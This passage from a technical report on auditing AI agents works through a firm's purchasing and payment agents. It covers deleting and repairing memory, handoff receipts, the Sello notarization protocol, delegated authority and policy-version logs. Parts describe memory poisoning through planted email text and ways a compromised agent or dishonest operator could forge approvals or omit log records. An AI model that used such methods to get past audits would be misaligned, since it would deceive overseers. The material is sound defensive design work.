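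Deleting every copy of a piece of information may not remove it, because an agent can sometimes infer it from other records. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *MemCut*, hid 456 secrets in fifteen conversations averaging 2,893 turns each. For each secret, one message stated it outright, and a reader could also infer it by combining eight others. For instance, a contract might name a firm, a filing might name the firm's owner, and a dinner booking might name the owner's spouse. The researchers tested five memory designs with four models. After each deletion, they asked the same question about the secret twice, first using the system's own search and then giving the model all the surviving evidence directly.

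| What the researchers deleted | Secrets recoverable from the surviving evidence |
|---|---|
| The message stating the secret, and everything derived from it | 85–99% |
| Also the ten messages that search ranked highest | 48–86% |
| Also ten messages that a model chose from twenty search results | 39–76% |

Ten extra deletions could have protected any secret, since at most five messages needed to be removed. The searches often missed those messages because the messages did not resemble the deletion request. A secret could also remain recoverable when the agent failed to answer. In one setup, after the most careful deletion, the agent answered correctly through its own search for only 7.5 percent of the secrets, but the remaining evidence still revealed 41.4 percent. Zhang, Cao and colleagues designed the secrets to leave such evidence, so the rates for ordinary facts may be lower.

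The same thing could happen with the Norden limit. If the purchasing agent remembers paying a €9,600 invoice without a second approval and needing one for a €10,300 invoice, it could infer the old limit even after the firm has deleted every sentence that states it. The firm can't reasonably delete its payment history to prevent this. A clear entry with the current limit and its start date gives the agent a reason not to rely on the limit it inferred from older payments.

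Tracing links and searching for similar content work best together. In *MemLeak* (2026), a study of agents whose memory included images, following the recorded links reduced leakage after deletion from 48.7 to 12.0 percent. Having a model then look for remaining images related to the deleted facts reduced leakage to 2.0 percent, or 6 of 300 cases. But the model marked 21 percent of the remaining images for removal, so a person should check such a list before the firm deletes anything on it.

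### How well repair works

Zhao, Dai and colleagues tested what happens to memory entries when a source they depend on changes. They used records of agents calling tools and working across several sessions, then deleted or corrected sources or changed the tools. Six existing memory systems left between 69.8 and 94.3 percent of the affected entries in use. Between 92.4 and 99.7 percent of the agents' later actions used invalid information.

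Their own method left none in use, but this follows from its design, because it suspends every entry the links lead to. The guarantee holds only if no link is missing. When the researchers removed 1 percent of the links at random, 17.7 percent of the affected entries stayed in use, and removing 5 percent raised this to 61.8 percent. One missing link can hide a chain of later entries. P-4 is such a case, and the trace would also have missed anything the payment agent had derived from it.

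The harness should therefore create these links itself rather than rely on the agent's citations, which often omit relevant sources. Whenever the model writes a new entry, the harness should record every entry that was in the model's input. Some of these will not have influenced the new entry, so a correction may suspend more entries than necessary.

Repair also restores only part of what it suspends. After a correction, the method returned 45 percent of the candidates for repair to use in one set of tests and 33 percent in the other. After a deletion, it returned 22 and 5 percent, since many entries could not be rebuilt without the deleted source. A firm with hundreds of affected entries may not want to attempt them all. Zhao, Dai and colleagues choose the set with the highest value of:

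Σ *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ − *λ* Σ *c*ᵢ*x*ᵢ

Here *x*ᵢ is 1 if the firm repairs entry *i* and 0 if it doesn't, *w*ᵢ is the entry's value, *c*ᵢ is the cost of repairing it, and *λ* is the weight given to cost. The method repairs an entry only if it also repairs every affected entry needed to rebuild it. This achieved 91 to 94 percent of what attempting every repair did, at 57 to 76 percent of the cost.

The final check on rebuilt entries also matters. The false-pass rate was 88.6 percent when the researchers checked only the entries' format, and 29.8 percent when they checked only performance on old tasks. The full set of checks had no false passes in their tests, but the researchers warn that an entry could pass and still be wrong in a new situation.

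### Stale and planted entries

M-17 became stale because the policy changed, even if nothing in the purchasing agent's conversations contradicted it. Agents are bad at noticing this kind of change. AAIF cites the STALE benchmark, which has 400 scenarios in which later information implicitly invalidates an entry. The best model tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 55.2 percent of the questions correctly. Models were better at recognizing that something was out of date than at acting on it. Ding and colleagues similarly found that agents usually violated a user's earlier correction even when they had recalled it. The firm should therefore test whether the agents request an approval, which is a stronger test than asking them what the limit is.

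A planted entry is false from the start. If Norden's invoice email had contained the sentence in M-17, the purchasing agent might have saved that sentence as the firm's own rule and not used it for weeks. To trace the entry, an investigator needs the original email, a record that it came from outside the firm, and the links from it to every later entry. If a model summarizes the email, the summary must keep the record of outside origin. Otherwise the summary appears to be the agent's own work, and its source looks more trustworthy than it was.

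Checking entries only when they are written is not enough to catch such entries. According to AAIF, the MemPoison benchmark tested 1,227 cases on three memory designs and found weaknesses in defences that rely on this check alone, partly because entries that look harmless individually can become harmful in combination. The firm may therefore discover a planted entry only after agents have used it, and would then need the same links and retrieval logs as for M-17.

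### A pilot test of memory records

Ding and colleagues built the Always-On Evaluation Protocol, a small test of whether memory systems keep the information needed for corrections. The test gives a system a series of events, such as a restart, a deletion request, a withdrawn permission or an untrusted instruction, followed by questions about the resulting state. Ordinary software scores the answers. Fifteen checks cover duties such as recording a deletion, refusing a task whose permission has expired, reporting a conflict between two people, and logging a rollback. Another 41 detect content that should not appear.

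| Memory system | Duties met, of 15 | Leakage checks passed, of 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Reference program that applies the test's rules | 15 | 41 |
| No memory | 0 | 41 |
| All events stored, most recent retrieved | 7 | 40 |
| All events given to the model | 7 | 40 |
| All events stored, similar ones retrieved | 7 | 40 |
| Extracted facts, in the style of mem0 | 4 | 38 |
| The mem0 package itself | 3 | 36 |

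A system with no memory never leaks, so the test scores each duty separately. The three systems that stored full events searched in different ways but met and failed the same duties. Their records showed whether someone had deleted a value, but had no field for the current state of a permission or for an unresolved conflict. Extracting short facts removed even more of this information.

The pilot had only nine event patterns, and the memory systems in the table ran with one small model. Three other small models did no better when given all the events. The reference program's perfect score shows only that a system can meet the duties. Ding and colleagues did not add the missing fields to mem0 and repeat the test, so they cannot tell whether the problem is extraction itself or the lack of those fields in the tested setup. They say the results are not a ranking of products.

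### Who may approve a change

The person whose words led to an entry is often the best judge of what they meant. Only the finance manager can say whether her message of 3 February covered all Norden invoices or just one. But the employee whose invoices the agent handles should not be able to raise the limit by correcting M-17, because that would let a user change the spending policy through the agent's memory. Ding and colleagues therefore give users direct authority only within a stated scope, and give none to emails and web pages.

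An administrator can suspend entries across several agents at once, which a user usually can't do. But administrators may not know what an entry was supposed to mean, and an administrator who is responsible for a fault has a motive to remove the evidence. Administrators should be able to add new versions of an entry but not erase its history, and another person should approve any permanent deletion.

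The agent is the quickest to act and already writes most entries. Ding and colleagues cite an audit of 2,050 real memory entries, which found that systems had created 96 percent of them without the user's authorization. But the agent may be repeating its own mistake or following a planted instruction. It could reasonably propose a correction. It could also suspend an entry that conflicts with the current policy, because a person can easily reverse a suspension. It should not approve an entry that relaxes a control on its own actions. For M-17, that decision belongs to whoever is responsible for the spending policy.

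Infantado and Leroux's model supports this division with a "candidate" state for entries awaiting review. Ordinary searches exclude candidates and, by default, entries that nobody has corroborated. M-17 was active but unverified, so under these defaults the purchasing agent would have received it only if the harness's search had included unverified entries.

Reviewing every entry by hand would be slow. In one run reported in *Forget the Lineage*, a model wrote 967 entries from 2,795 conversation turns. At 30 seconds each, a person would need about eight hours to review them, and would probably stop reading carefully long before the end. Automatic checks are faster, but the models that Liu and Zhao tested let most unsupported entries through. A sensible compromise is to accept harmless preferences without human review and have a person review entries that affect payments, permissions or approvals,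 with the source passage next to the proposed text.

Even a careful reviewer would have approved M-17 on 3 February, because the limit was correct that day, so the firm also needs to review entries whenever their sources change. On 10 March, a search for entries that cited version 3 of the spending policy would have found M-17 two days before the payment. The search would have missed P-4, because its only recorded source was a message from another agent.

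## Receipts for work handed from one agent to another

The source recorded for P-4, "message from purchasing agent", doesn't identify the message or show that the limit came from M-17. The handoff on 12 March leaves the same gap if the payment agent's log shows only that a task arrived. A handoff receipt is meant to fill this gap with a signed record of what one party transferred to another, under what authority and with what result.

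### What crosses in a handoff

Suppose the purchasing agent's message at 10:02 reads: "Pay Norden invoice 2291, €8,400, by 14 March. It's under €10,000, so it needs no second approval." The agent had much more material than this when it wrote the message.

| Part of the handoff | What the purchasing agent had | What the message conveyed |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Pay invoice 2291 by 14 March, if it matches the order | Pay invoice 2291 by 14 March |
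| Context | Norden's email, the order, and its own earlier steps | Nothing |
| Constraints | M-17, which is unverified and cites version 3 of S-2 | "It needs no second approval" |
| Data | The invoice file and Norden's bank details | The invoice number and the amount |
| Authority | A grant to handle invoices for one employee | Nothing |

The constraint loses the most information in the summary. The purchasing agent's memory store recorded the limit's source, its date and that nobody had checked it. The payment agent received the limit without these details, so it looks like a company rule, and nothing indicates that the agent should look up the current policy.

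Passing on the whole conversation would preserve these details, and the OpenAI toolkit described earlier does this by default. But the payment agent would also receive emails about other suppliers, and any malicious instruction in them would reach an agent that can move money. A firm may therefore have good reason to pass on a summary instead, provided it keeps a record of what it summarized.

Permission records don't fill this gap. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework for identifying agents and granting them access. The paper calls an agent's task its "mission" and notes that it usually arrives in ordinary language. The mission then has to be translated into requests for particular permissions, but the framework doesn't cover that step. Software could follow the framework and record that the payment agent was allowed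 to pay, without recording how "deal with today's invoices" became "pay Norden €8,400".

An example by Nian and colleagues has the same gap. The log records one agent's call to an outside service, but not which agent delegated the task or that the system chose the skill during the run.

### A receipt for the Norden invoice

The receipt below would connect the payment to the message and the memory behind it. The table shortens each hash to four characters.

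| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Receipt | R-58 |
| Sender | Purchasing agent, acting for the employee whose invoices it handles |
| Receiver | Payment agent |
| Task | Pay Norden invoice 2291, €8,400 |
| Material passed | Message (8d20), invoice file (41fa), Norden's bank details (c7b3) |
| Constraints | Pay once, by 14 March; no second approval, according to M-17, version 1 |
| Grant | G-12b, issued on the basis of G-12 |
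| Policy version | S-2, version 3, as cited in M-17 |
| Acceptance | Accepted by the payment agent at 10:02 |
| Result | Paid; hash of the bank's confirmation (e95c) |
| Parent receipt | R-51, in which the employee gave the purchasing agent the day's invoices |

Nobody can sign all of this at once, because the result doesn't exist yet when the handoff takes place. The receipt therefore needs three parts, and each later part includes a hash of the one before:

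*offer* = Sign_S(task, hashes of the material, constraints, grant, policy version, parent)

*acceptance* = Sign_R(*H*(*offer*), decision, time)

*result* = Sign_R(*H*(*acceptance*), outcome, *H*(bank's confirmation))

Sign_S and Sign_R are the signatures of the sender and the receiver, and *H* is the hash function. If someone later changes "no second approval" in the offer to "get a second approval", the hash in the acceptance no longer matches. A receiver that declines the task should sign a refusal in the same way. Otherwise an auditor can't tell a task that the payment agent refused from one that never reached it.

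The harness has to sign the receipt, because Kasselman and colleagues require that the language model never have access to the agent's credentials. A malicious instruction could lead the model to disclose them. "Accepted by the payment agent" therefore shows that the agent's harness accepted the task, but not that the model took every constraint into account.

For this invoice, the policy version may be the most useful field. The payment agent's harness could check "version 3" against the firm's list of policies, find that version 4 had replaced it on 10 March, and send the task back before any money moved. The field records the version the sender relied on, which may differ from the version that governed the payment.

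The parent receipt lets an investigator trace a payment back from the bank's confirmation to R-58, then to R-51 and the employee. If the purchasing agent splits a batch into twenty payments, all twenty receipts name the same parent. If an agent combines work from several others, its receipt must name several parents, and a format that allows only one would lose part of the history.

### What a hash proves

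The receipt contains a hash of the message, 8d20, rather than the message itself. If the firm still has the message and its hash matches, the firm can show that this is the text the payment agent accepted. Nobody can recover the text from the hash, so if the firm deletes the message after a month, an auditor can still check a copy that someone else produces, but otherwise can't learn whether the message mentioned the €10,000 limit.

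The firm therefore has to keep the content as well as the receipt, and store the content so that it can be found from the hash. It can keep the content in a restricted system and share the receipt more widely. Norden's bank details, for example, need not appear in every log that refers to R-58.

Hashing also requires an agreed format. If one system writes the amount as "8400" and another as "8400.00", the hashes differ even though the invoices are the same, and an auditor might suspect tampering. A matching hash shows only which data was handed over. The receiving harness may have shortened the message before giving it to the model, so the firm still needs the stored model input to know what the payment agent's model received.

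### Who should sign

A signature ties a statement to a key, but the key's holder can still sign a false statement or refuse to sign a true one, so which lies remain possible depends on who signs.

| Signer | A lie this prevents | A lie this permits |
|---|---|---|
| Sending agent | It can't later deny the message it signed | It can sign a warning that it never delivered |
| Operator's gateway | Neither agent can misreport a message that went through the gateway | The operator can leave out a message or sign an altered copy |
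| Receiving agent | The sender can't claim that the receiver accepted a warning it never got | The receiver can sign a shortened message, or sign nothing and deny the handoff |
| Both agents | Neither can change the agreed text alone | Together they can agree on a false text |

When a receipt requires signatures from both agents, the purchasing agent signs the offer first, and the payment agent could then pay the invoice without ever signing the acceptance. The firm can prevent this by withholding permission to pay until the payment agent has signed.

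Two signatures also prove little if one party controls both keys. The purchasing and payment agents belong to the same firm and may run in the same harness. An administrator with access to both keys could write and sign a new offer and a matching acceptance. A receipt signed only by these two agents helps the firm find its own faults, but Norden would have no more reason to trust it than any other statement by the firm. An outsider would need at least one signature from someone independent of the firm.

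### How Sello works

In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) argues that the service an agent calls should sign the record, because it receives the agent's request and has no part in running the agent. He compares the service to a notary. His protocol, Sello, distinguishes the agent's owner, on whose behalf it acts, from the operator who runs it. Suppose that in the Norden case the firm rents its payment agent from a software vendor. The firm is then the owner, the vendor is the operator, and the bank is the service.

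Beforehand, the firm creates a pair of encryption keys and keeps the private one. The authorization server puts the public key into the access token it issues for the payment agent and signs the token. The protocol then works as follows:

1. The payment agent sends the bank a payment request with the token. The bank checks the token's signature and takes the firm's public key from it. The vendor can't substitute its own key, because any change to the token invalidates the signature.
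2. The bank makes the payment or refuses it.
3. The bank writes down what it observed: an identifier derived from the token, the type of action, a hash of the request, a hash of the response, the time, and whether the request succeeded, failed or met with a refusal. It may add fields of its own.
4. It encrypts this record with the firm's public key, so that only the firm can read it.
5. It signs the encrypted record with its own key.
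6. It submits the result to a public transparency log, a Merkle tree of the kind described earlier, whose root independent witnesses also sign.
7. The log returns a proof that it contains the receipt.

To review the agent's work, the firm calculates the hash of the token and searches the log for receipts that contain that hash. For each receipt, the firm checks the log's proof, looks up the bank's public key in a registry, verifies the signature and decrypts the record. It needs nothing from the vendor to do this. If the vendor's log shows no payment to Norden on 12 March but the bank's receipt shows one, the firm knows that the vendor's log is incomplete.

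The receipt holds hashes of the request and response, so the firm can check whether a copy of the request is accurate but can't read the request from the receipt. If the vendor supplied a copy with €4,800 in place of €8,400, its hash wouldn't match the one in the receipt, and the firm would know the copy was false. The receipt would show the true amount only if the bank had recorded it in an optional field.

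Sello also deals with stolen keys. A thief with the bank's signing key could backdate a forged receipt, so when the bank revokes a key, Sello uses the time the log added each receipt and ignores the date inside it. It rejects everything signed with that key and added at or after the revocation. Forged receipts logged between the theft and the revocation still pass.

Figuera counts other agents among the services that could sign receipts, so in principle Sello could cover the handoff, with the payment agent signing for what it received from the purchasing agent. In this example, though, the firm wants to check the payment agent's vendor, and a receipt from the vendor is no more independent than the vendor's log. Sello is strongest at the end of the chain, where an outside party such as the bank acts on the request. For the handoff between the two agents, the firm still needs a receipt signed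 by both.

### What Sello costs and what it misses

Figuera timed the cryptographic work on an Apple M2 laptop. In runs of 1,000 receipts, creating one took the service a median of 0.45 milliseconds, and checking one took the owner 0.28 milliseconds. A receipt is 467 bytes regardless of the size of the request. A firm could check 100,000 receipts in about 32 seconds.

The test used a mock log inside the same program, so the figures don't include the time needed to reach a public log. Figuera suggests that a service answer the agent immediately and publish the receipt in the background. The agent then doesn't have to wait, but if the bank's system failed after answering but before publishing, the payment could go through without a receipt.

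A missing receipt is hard to interpret because an agent that calls no participating service produces none, whether it was idle or worked through other channels. Figuera suggests having selected services send the owner regular signals, so that a gap would stand out, but he has not built this, and an operator could block the signals too.

The log may also return only some of the receipts. If it contains twenty for the payment agent's token and returns ten, each of the ten still passes every check. This can happen without dishonesty. Sigstore Rekor, the public log that Sello uses as its reference, does not index the token's hash, so searching by that hash may need additional software. Figuera lists three ways to get a complete set: the log could sign a statement that its answer is complete, the owner could download the whole log and search it, or services could publish each receipt in several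 independent logs.

Encryption hides the contents of a receipt but not which service signed it or which token it belongs to. An outsider could therefore count how often one token appears with the bank's signature. An auditor who knows the token could also notice if the firm disclosed only five of the eight receipts in the log. A firm that loses its private key can no longer read its past receipts.

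The protocol assumes that at least one of the services the agent calls is honest, and it works better with more independent services. A bank that colluded with the vendor could sign for a payment that never took place, and the false receipt would look like a genuine one. A genuine action often involves several services, so it would be suspicious if the other receipts were missing, but Figuera doesn't claim this would be proof. A service could also sign the same event twice. Owners can treat receipts with the same token, second, action and hashes as one event, though that rule could merge two genuine, identical calls made in the same second.

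Receipts only help if services issue them, and Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at zero. A bank would pay to issue receipts, while its customers would get the benefit. He suggests this could change if regulators required receipts, payment networks settled only transactions that have one, or customers paid more to services that provide them. All three are speculative. Until then, the firm can get much of the benefit from the bank's ordinary statement, which comes from an independent party but doesn't identify the agent or its token.

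### Other receipt formats

Figuera compares Sello with seven other formats. Most place the signing key with the agent or its operator.

| Format | Who signs | Public log |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Receipts | The agent's platform | No |
| Agent Passport System | The agent that acts | No |
| Pipelock | A program that the operator runs beside the agent | No |
| Signed decision receipts (Farley) | Whoever runs a proxy between the agent and its tools | No |
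| AgentROA | The operator's outgoing gateway | Yes |
| Attested Intelligence | A proxy within the operator's control | Partly |
| Signet | The called server signs its responses | No |
| Sello | The called service | Yes |

In Figuera's scoring, only Sello has all four properties he looks for: a signature by the receiver, encryption to the owner, a public log, and a way for the owner to find the receipts. This is expected, because he chose the properties and designed Sello to have them. He also scores Signet as lacking receiver-side signing, although he reports that since version 0.4 the called server signs its responses with its own key. By that description, Signet appears closer to Sello on this property than its score suggests.

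The other formats can suit a firm that isn't worried about a dishonest operator. For example, a firm that runs its own agents and mainly wants to find faults can use a gateway that signs every call, which doesn't require cooperation from outside services. The Agent Passport System addresses a different threat, so it has the acting agent sign.

### Passing on authority

A receipt can prove that the purchasing agent requested a payment without proving that it was entitled to request it. Kasselman and colleagues base entitlement on OAuth, the permission standard introduced earlier. An access token identifies the agent and, in a separate field, the person or system it acts for. The bank's log can then show "payment agent, for this employee". If the agent used the employee's password instead, the log would show only the employee.

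The record would be wrong if the purchasing agent took the easiest way to pass on authority and sent its own token along with the invoice, because the bank would see the purchasing agent's name on a payment made by the payment agent. Kasselman and colleagues warn against a similar shortcut, in which a tool forwards an agent's token to another service, because it makes theft and misuse easier.

They recommend that the party making the next call present the token it received to an authorization server, which exchanges it for a new one for the next service. For calls within one service, they suggest a short-lived transaction token tied to the details of one transaction. A thief who found such a token in a log could not use it for a larger amount.

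At each handoff, the permission should stay the same or become narrower:

*P*₀ ⊇ *P*₁ ⊇ *P*₂

Here *P*₀ is everything the employee may do, *P*₁ is what the purchasing agent may do on her behalf, and *P*₂ is what the payment agent may do.

| Holder | Permission |
|---|---|
| Employee (*P*₀) | Arrange payment of any supplier's invoice |
| Purchasing agent (*P*₁) | Request payment of invoices up to €20,000 each, today |
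| Payment agent (*P*₂) | Pay Norden €8,400 for invoice 2291, once, before 10:15 |

If the receipts state each agent's permissions in a comparable form, an auditor can check each step separately. If a payment agent had permission to pay any supplier, the auditor would find a fault at the second handoff, even if the agent never used the extra permission.

An action can stay within narrow permissions and still be wrong. The €8,400 payment fits *P*₂ exactly but lacks the second approval that version 4 requires. That approval becomes a condition of payment only if a rule in the authorization server, the gateway or the bank enforces it.

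Exchanging tokens also helps the audit. When the authorization server issues G-12b on the basis of G-12, it logs that authority passed from the purchasing agent to the payment agent, and when. If another team runs that server, the firm has a record of the handoff that neither agent's harness wrote. The firm still needs a receipt with a hash of the message, because the server's log won't include the sentence about the €10,000 limit.

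A payment request to a bank usually goes to another organization with its own authorization server. In that case, the agent exchanges its token for a signed grant that the bank's server recognizes, then presents the grant to get a token for the bank. Some of the evidence is now in the bank's systems, so the firm should send a shared correlation identifier with the request. In its own records, the firm should log the token's identifier or hash rather than the complete token, which a thief could use.

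### A confirmation without a grant

Before an agent does something risky, many products ask the user to confirm it in the chat window. Zhao and colleagues use a constructed case to show why a record of that click may not prove that anyone authorized the action.

In one example, a firm's agent summarizes documents and emails them. Version 3 of the firm's policy P-7 covers every email with an attachment that goes to an outside address. It requires the authorization server to issue a grant naming the recipient and the attachment's hash, and a signed-in person to approve that grant before the agent sends the email. Three emails from March are supported by different evidence.

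| Email | Agent's log | Authorization server's log | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| tx-19 | Names grant g-5531 | A user approved that grant for the same recipient and attachment | Complied |
| tx-23 | Shows a confirmation in the chat window and no grant | Complete, with no matching grant | Violated |
| tx-31 | Shows no grant and no correlation identifier | Lost for that hour | Undecidable |

For tx-19, the server recorded the approval at 10:02:11, and the mail gateway recorded the delivery four seconds later, with a matching recipient and attachment. Three systems wrote these records separately. For tx-23, which went to a press address, the gateway also recorded the delivery, but the only evidence of approval is an entry that the agent's own interface wrote under the user's account.

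Zhao and colleagues find that the email broke P-7, which requires a grant. They don't dispute that the user may well have clicked "yes" and meant it. The requirement matters because the side under audit wrote the confirmation, so a faulty or compromised agent could have invented it. Even a genuine click doesn't establish what the window displayed. It might have shown one recipient while the agent sent the email to another.

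Kasselman and colleagues take the same position on chat confirmations, which they say "do not by themselves constitute authorization". An agent that needs a person's consent should ask the authorization server, which can contact the person directly, for example by phone notification. The server then issues the grant, and the agent's interface never handles the approval. They admit this part of the design is unfinished. The existing protocol is built for requests that an application starts, and fits poorly when an agent needs confirmation partway through a task.

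In the Norden case, the purchasing agent might have written, "The finance manager approved this in chat." The payment agent should treat this as a claim and look for the grant. The receipt should contain the grant's identifier, because any number of agents can repeat a claim of approval when nobody approved anything.

### Approval for exact arguments

A grant is useful evidence only if it covers what the agent did. Suppose the finance manager approves "a payment to Norden", and the payment agent sends €8,400 to an account number from a forged email. The approval is real, but it left open the one detail that mattered. For a payment, a grant *g* should cover an action *a* only if all of the following hold:

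- the payee's account, the invoice number and the amount in *a* are the ones in *g*;
- the person approved *g* before *a* took place;
- *g* had not expired, and nobody had withdrawn it;
- no earlier payment had used *g*.

The gateway can check these conditions before the payment, and an auditor can check them afterwards from the same fields. If the payment agent changes the amount after approval, the grant no longer applies and the agent has to ask again.

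Zhao and colleagues prove that these details can't be left to the agent's side. Suppose a policy requires a person to approve every action with its exact arguments. If the independent records lack such an approval for some action, or omit one of the values, no rule that avoids wrong answers can confirm full compliance. The proof uses the same reasoning as their earlier one about missing payments.

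People may stop reading approval requests if an agent sends one for every payment. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this risk and allow one grant to cover a batch. In their email policy, a grant can list several documents for one recipient, and a person approves the list once. The finance manager could likewise approve a list of twelve invoices with their accounts and amounts. An auditor can check each payment against the list, which would be impossible with a general permission to "pay this week's invoices". However, the grant doesn't show that the manager read the whole list or understood it.

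### The IETF drafts

The IETF publishes proposals for standards as Internet-Drafts, which expire after six months at most unless someone updates or replaces them. Anyone can submit a draft, and individual submissions usually have the submitter's surname in the file name. A file name that starts with "draft-ietf" means that a working group has adopted the document. The group has agreed to work on the text, but it may still change or fail to become a standard.

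The IETF's working group on workload identity, WIMSE, has adopted Kasselman and colleagues' framework, according to the IETF's record of the draft, last updated on 9 September. The framework's six authors, who work for Defakto Security, AWS, Zscaler, Ping Identity, OpenAI and Okta, published version 03 as an individual submission on 6 July 2026. The document draft-ietf-wimse-aims replaces that draft, and Zhao and colleagues cite version 00 of the replacement, dated September 2026.

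According to IETF minutes from a June meeting, Yaron Sheffer supported taking up the work but said the text felt like a "shopping list of standards". He found it unclear how the WIMSE and OAuth standards would fit together, especially for authorization.

Version 03 requires audit logs to reveal tampering and to include at least seven specific entries for each event. The right-hand column shows these entries for the Norden payment.

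| Minimum entry | Norden payment |
|---|---|
| The agent's verified identifier | Payment agent |
| The person or system for whom it acts | The employee |
| The resource or tool | Payment tool |
| The requested action and the authorization decision | Pay; allowed |
| The time and a correlation identifier | 12 March, 10:02; the task's identifier |
| Any risk assessment that influenced the decision | None |
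| Any withdrawal of access or other remedy, with its cause | None |

Zhao and colleagues point out that the minimum in version 00 likewise omits the arguments that determine an action's effect. A log that met this minimum could record the same entry, "pay; allowed", for a payment of €8,400 to Norden and for one of €84,000 to a stranger. Zhao and colleagues recommend adding the arguments and tying each approval to them. For a handoff, the minimum also lacks the material passed, the policy version and the parent receipt. Kasselman and colleagues recommend that operators be able to reconstruct a task's whole chain, including delegated authority and intermediate calls, but the seven entries in the minimum are not enough to do this.

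Several individual submissions to the IETF cover parts of this gap. A draft by Emirdag proposes that an independent custodian keep records of agents' actions, because operators can alter their own logs. It also aims to make omissions detectable, which is hard because the custodian can't record an action that nobody reports to it. Kühlewind proposes an architecture in which every participant writes its own records, which link the user's intent to the delegation, the authorization and the action. Of these submissions, Kühlewind's is the closest to the receipt for the Norden invoice.

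Other submissions focus on sessions or permissions. Stone (2026) proposes a single file that holds an agent's whole session and makes later changes to the file detectable. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records*, a draft by Birkholz, covers conversation records. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026) adapts Kasselman and colleagues' framework to platforms that host many agents for each customer. Carleton works for Anthropic, but the draft is an individual submission. *AID-1* (Watts, 2026) separates the validity of a signature from the signer's identity, the signer's authority and the evidence that an action took place, because these four are easy to confuse when they appear in one signed file.

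At least two submissions directly address evidence of consent. A framework for agent authorization that appeared at the IETF in July 2026 refers to a companion document on records of users' confirmations. *Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (wimse)*, an IETF list of drafts as of June 2026, includes one by Munoz on signed evidence of authorization for agents' actions. It is listed as a related draft, not one of the group's own. Farley's decision receipts and AgentROA, both in Figuera's comparison, are also individual submissions.

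A firm that wants receipts now would have to use formats that may change or disappear within months. It can limit the risk by storing the fields in its own system, recording which version of a format it used, and treating the signed file as an export. Changing formats then requires new software, but the firm can still verify its older receipts as long as it keeps the original signed files and the public keys needed to check them.

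## Tracing which policy version governed an action

The receipt for the Norden handoff lists version 3 of spending policy S-2 because M-17 cited that version. The receipt shows which text the purchasing agent relied on. To judge the payment, the firm also needs separate records of which version was in force at 10:02 on 12 March and which version the payment gateway used.

### What can govern an agent

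The written policy is one of several things that control what the payment agent does. Different people change them at different times, so each needs its own version identifier.

| What governs the agent | Who changes it | Identifier | In use at 10:02 on 12 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written policy | Finance department | Version number and hash of the text | S-2, version 4 |
| Machine-checked rules | Gateway team | Version number and hash of the rule files | Rules for S-2, version 3 |
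| System prompt | The agent's developers | Hash of the text sent to the model | Prompt 31 |
| Tool permissions | Administrators | Hash of the permission list | List 12 |
| Approval settings | Finance department and gateway team | Hash of the settings | Settings 7 |
| Model | The model's provider | Full name with release date | Release of 1 February |

The system prompt is the standing instructions that the harness gives the model with every task. Tool permissions determine which tools the agent can call and within what limits. Approval settings determine which calls need a person's approval and who can give or refuse it.

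If the firm recorded only "version 4" for the whole arrangement, nobody could see that the gateway's rules were still at version 3. A change in one row can also alter the agent's behaviour even if the other rows stay the same, for example when a new model responds differently to an old prompt.

The firm can still tie all six to an action with a single value. The harness writes a manifest, a short file that lists the identifier of each component, and calculates a hash of it:

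*manifest hash* = *H*(policy text, rules, system prompt, tool permissions, approval settings, model)

Each item in the brackets stands for that component's identifier. The harness then adds the manifest hash to the action record. Two payments with the same manifest hash ran under the same declared configuration. If the hashes differ, an investigator can compare the two manifests to see which component changed. As with the handoff receipts, the firm has to keep the content that was hashed, which in this case means every manifest and every file it lists.

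A manifest can be wrong if the harness fills it in from the files on disk, which may be newer than the copies in use. The harness should instead hash the prompt it sends and query the gateway to find out which rules it has loaded.

The entry for the model is weaker than the others because a customer can't calculate the hash of a model that runs on the provider's servers. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) proposes a record format for coding agents, with separate fields for the model a harness requested and the model that answered. In its example, the harness requests "claude-opus-4-8" and gets a release dated 1 July 2026. The format also has fields for policy files and their hashes, but only the harness version is mandatory, so a record can follow the format without identifying the model or any policy.

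### From a request to a decision record

A decision record is the stored result of checking one action against a policy version, with the inputs used. Open Policy Agent, or OPA, is an open-source program that checks structured requests against rules, and its documentation describes such a record in detail. If the firm's gateway used OPA, the check on the Norden payment would go as follows:

1. The payment request arrives at the gateway, which sends OPA the payee, the amount and any approvals it has found.
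2. OPA applies the rules it has already loaded. It downloads rules and data in a package called a bundle, and it does this in the background, so it doesn't fetch a new bundle for each request. At 10:02 the active bundle contains version 3.
3. OPA evaluates the inputs. The amount is under €10,000, so version 3 requires no second approval.
4. OPA returns "true" to the gateway, with an identifier for the decision.
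5. The gateway forwards the payment to the bank.
6. OPA sends the decision record to the firm's log server, usually in a batch with others.

The record would contain these fields, which come from Open Policy Agent's *Decision Logs*:

| Field | Entry for the Norden payment | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Decision identifier | D-7719 | Which decision an action record refers to |
| Trace identifier | The identifier of the gateway's request | Which other records belong to the request |
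| Time | 12 March, 10:02 | When OPA decided |
| Bundle revision | S-2, version 3 | Which rules OPA applied |
| Path | payments/allow | Which question the gateway asked |
| Input | Payment agent, Norden, €8,400, no second approval | Which facts OPA received |
| Result | True | What OPA answered |
| Requested by | The gateway's network address | Which system asked |
| Labels | OPA instance 2 and its software version | Which copy of OPA answered |

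The "requested by" field identifies the gateway, so the firm has to include the payment agent's identity in the input. OPA does not verify the input, so if the gateway wrongly reported a second approval, OPA would use that approval and record it.

OPA only makes the decision, and the gateway has to enforce it. A result of "true" or "false" doesn't prove whether the gateway stopped the payment or the bank moved any money. The decision identifier should therefore also appear in the action record.

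The bundle revision is a label that the bundle's publisher chooses. Open Policy Agent's *Bundles* gives the example of a commit hash from the version-control system Git. A commit hash depends on the contents of the files, whereas a publisher could accidentally use a label such as "version 3" for two different sets of rules. The revision also doesn't cover data that OPA receives from outside the bundle. If the €10,000 limit were in such data, someone could change it without changing the revision.

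The firm can configure OPA to remove or replace values in a log record before sending it, and OPA lists the fields it changed. This protects personal data, but an auditor can't recheck a spending limit without the amount. OPA can also drop whole records that match a rule. The example in its documentation drops the records of all requests that one set of rules allowed. With a similar setting for payments, the firm would have no record of the Norden decision, because the gateway allowed the payment.

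OPA also drops records if they arrive faster than a limit the firm has set. Its status reports can include a count of dropped records. The firm would then know that some were missing, but it couldn't identify them from the count.

### Four times for each policy version

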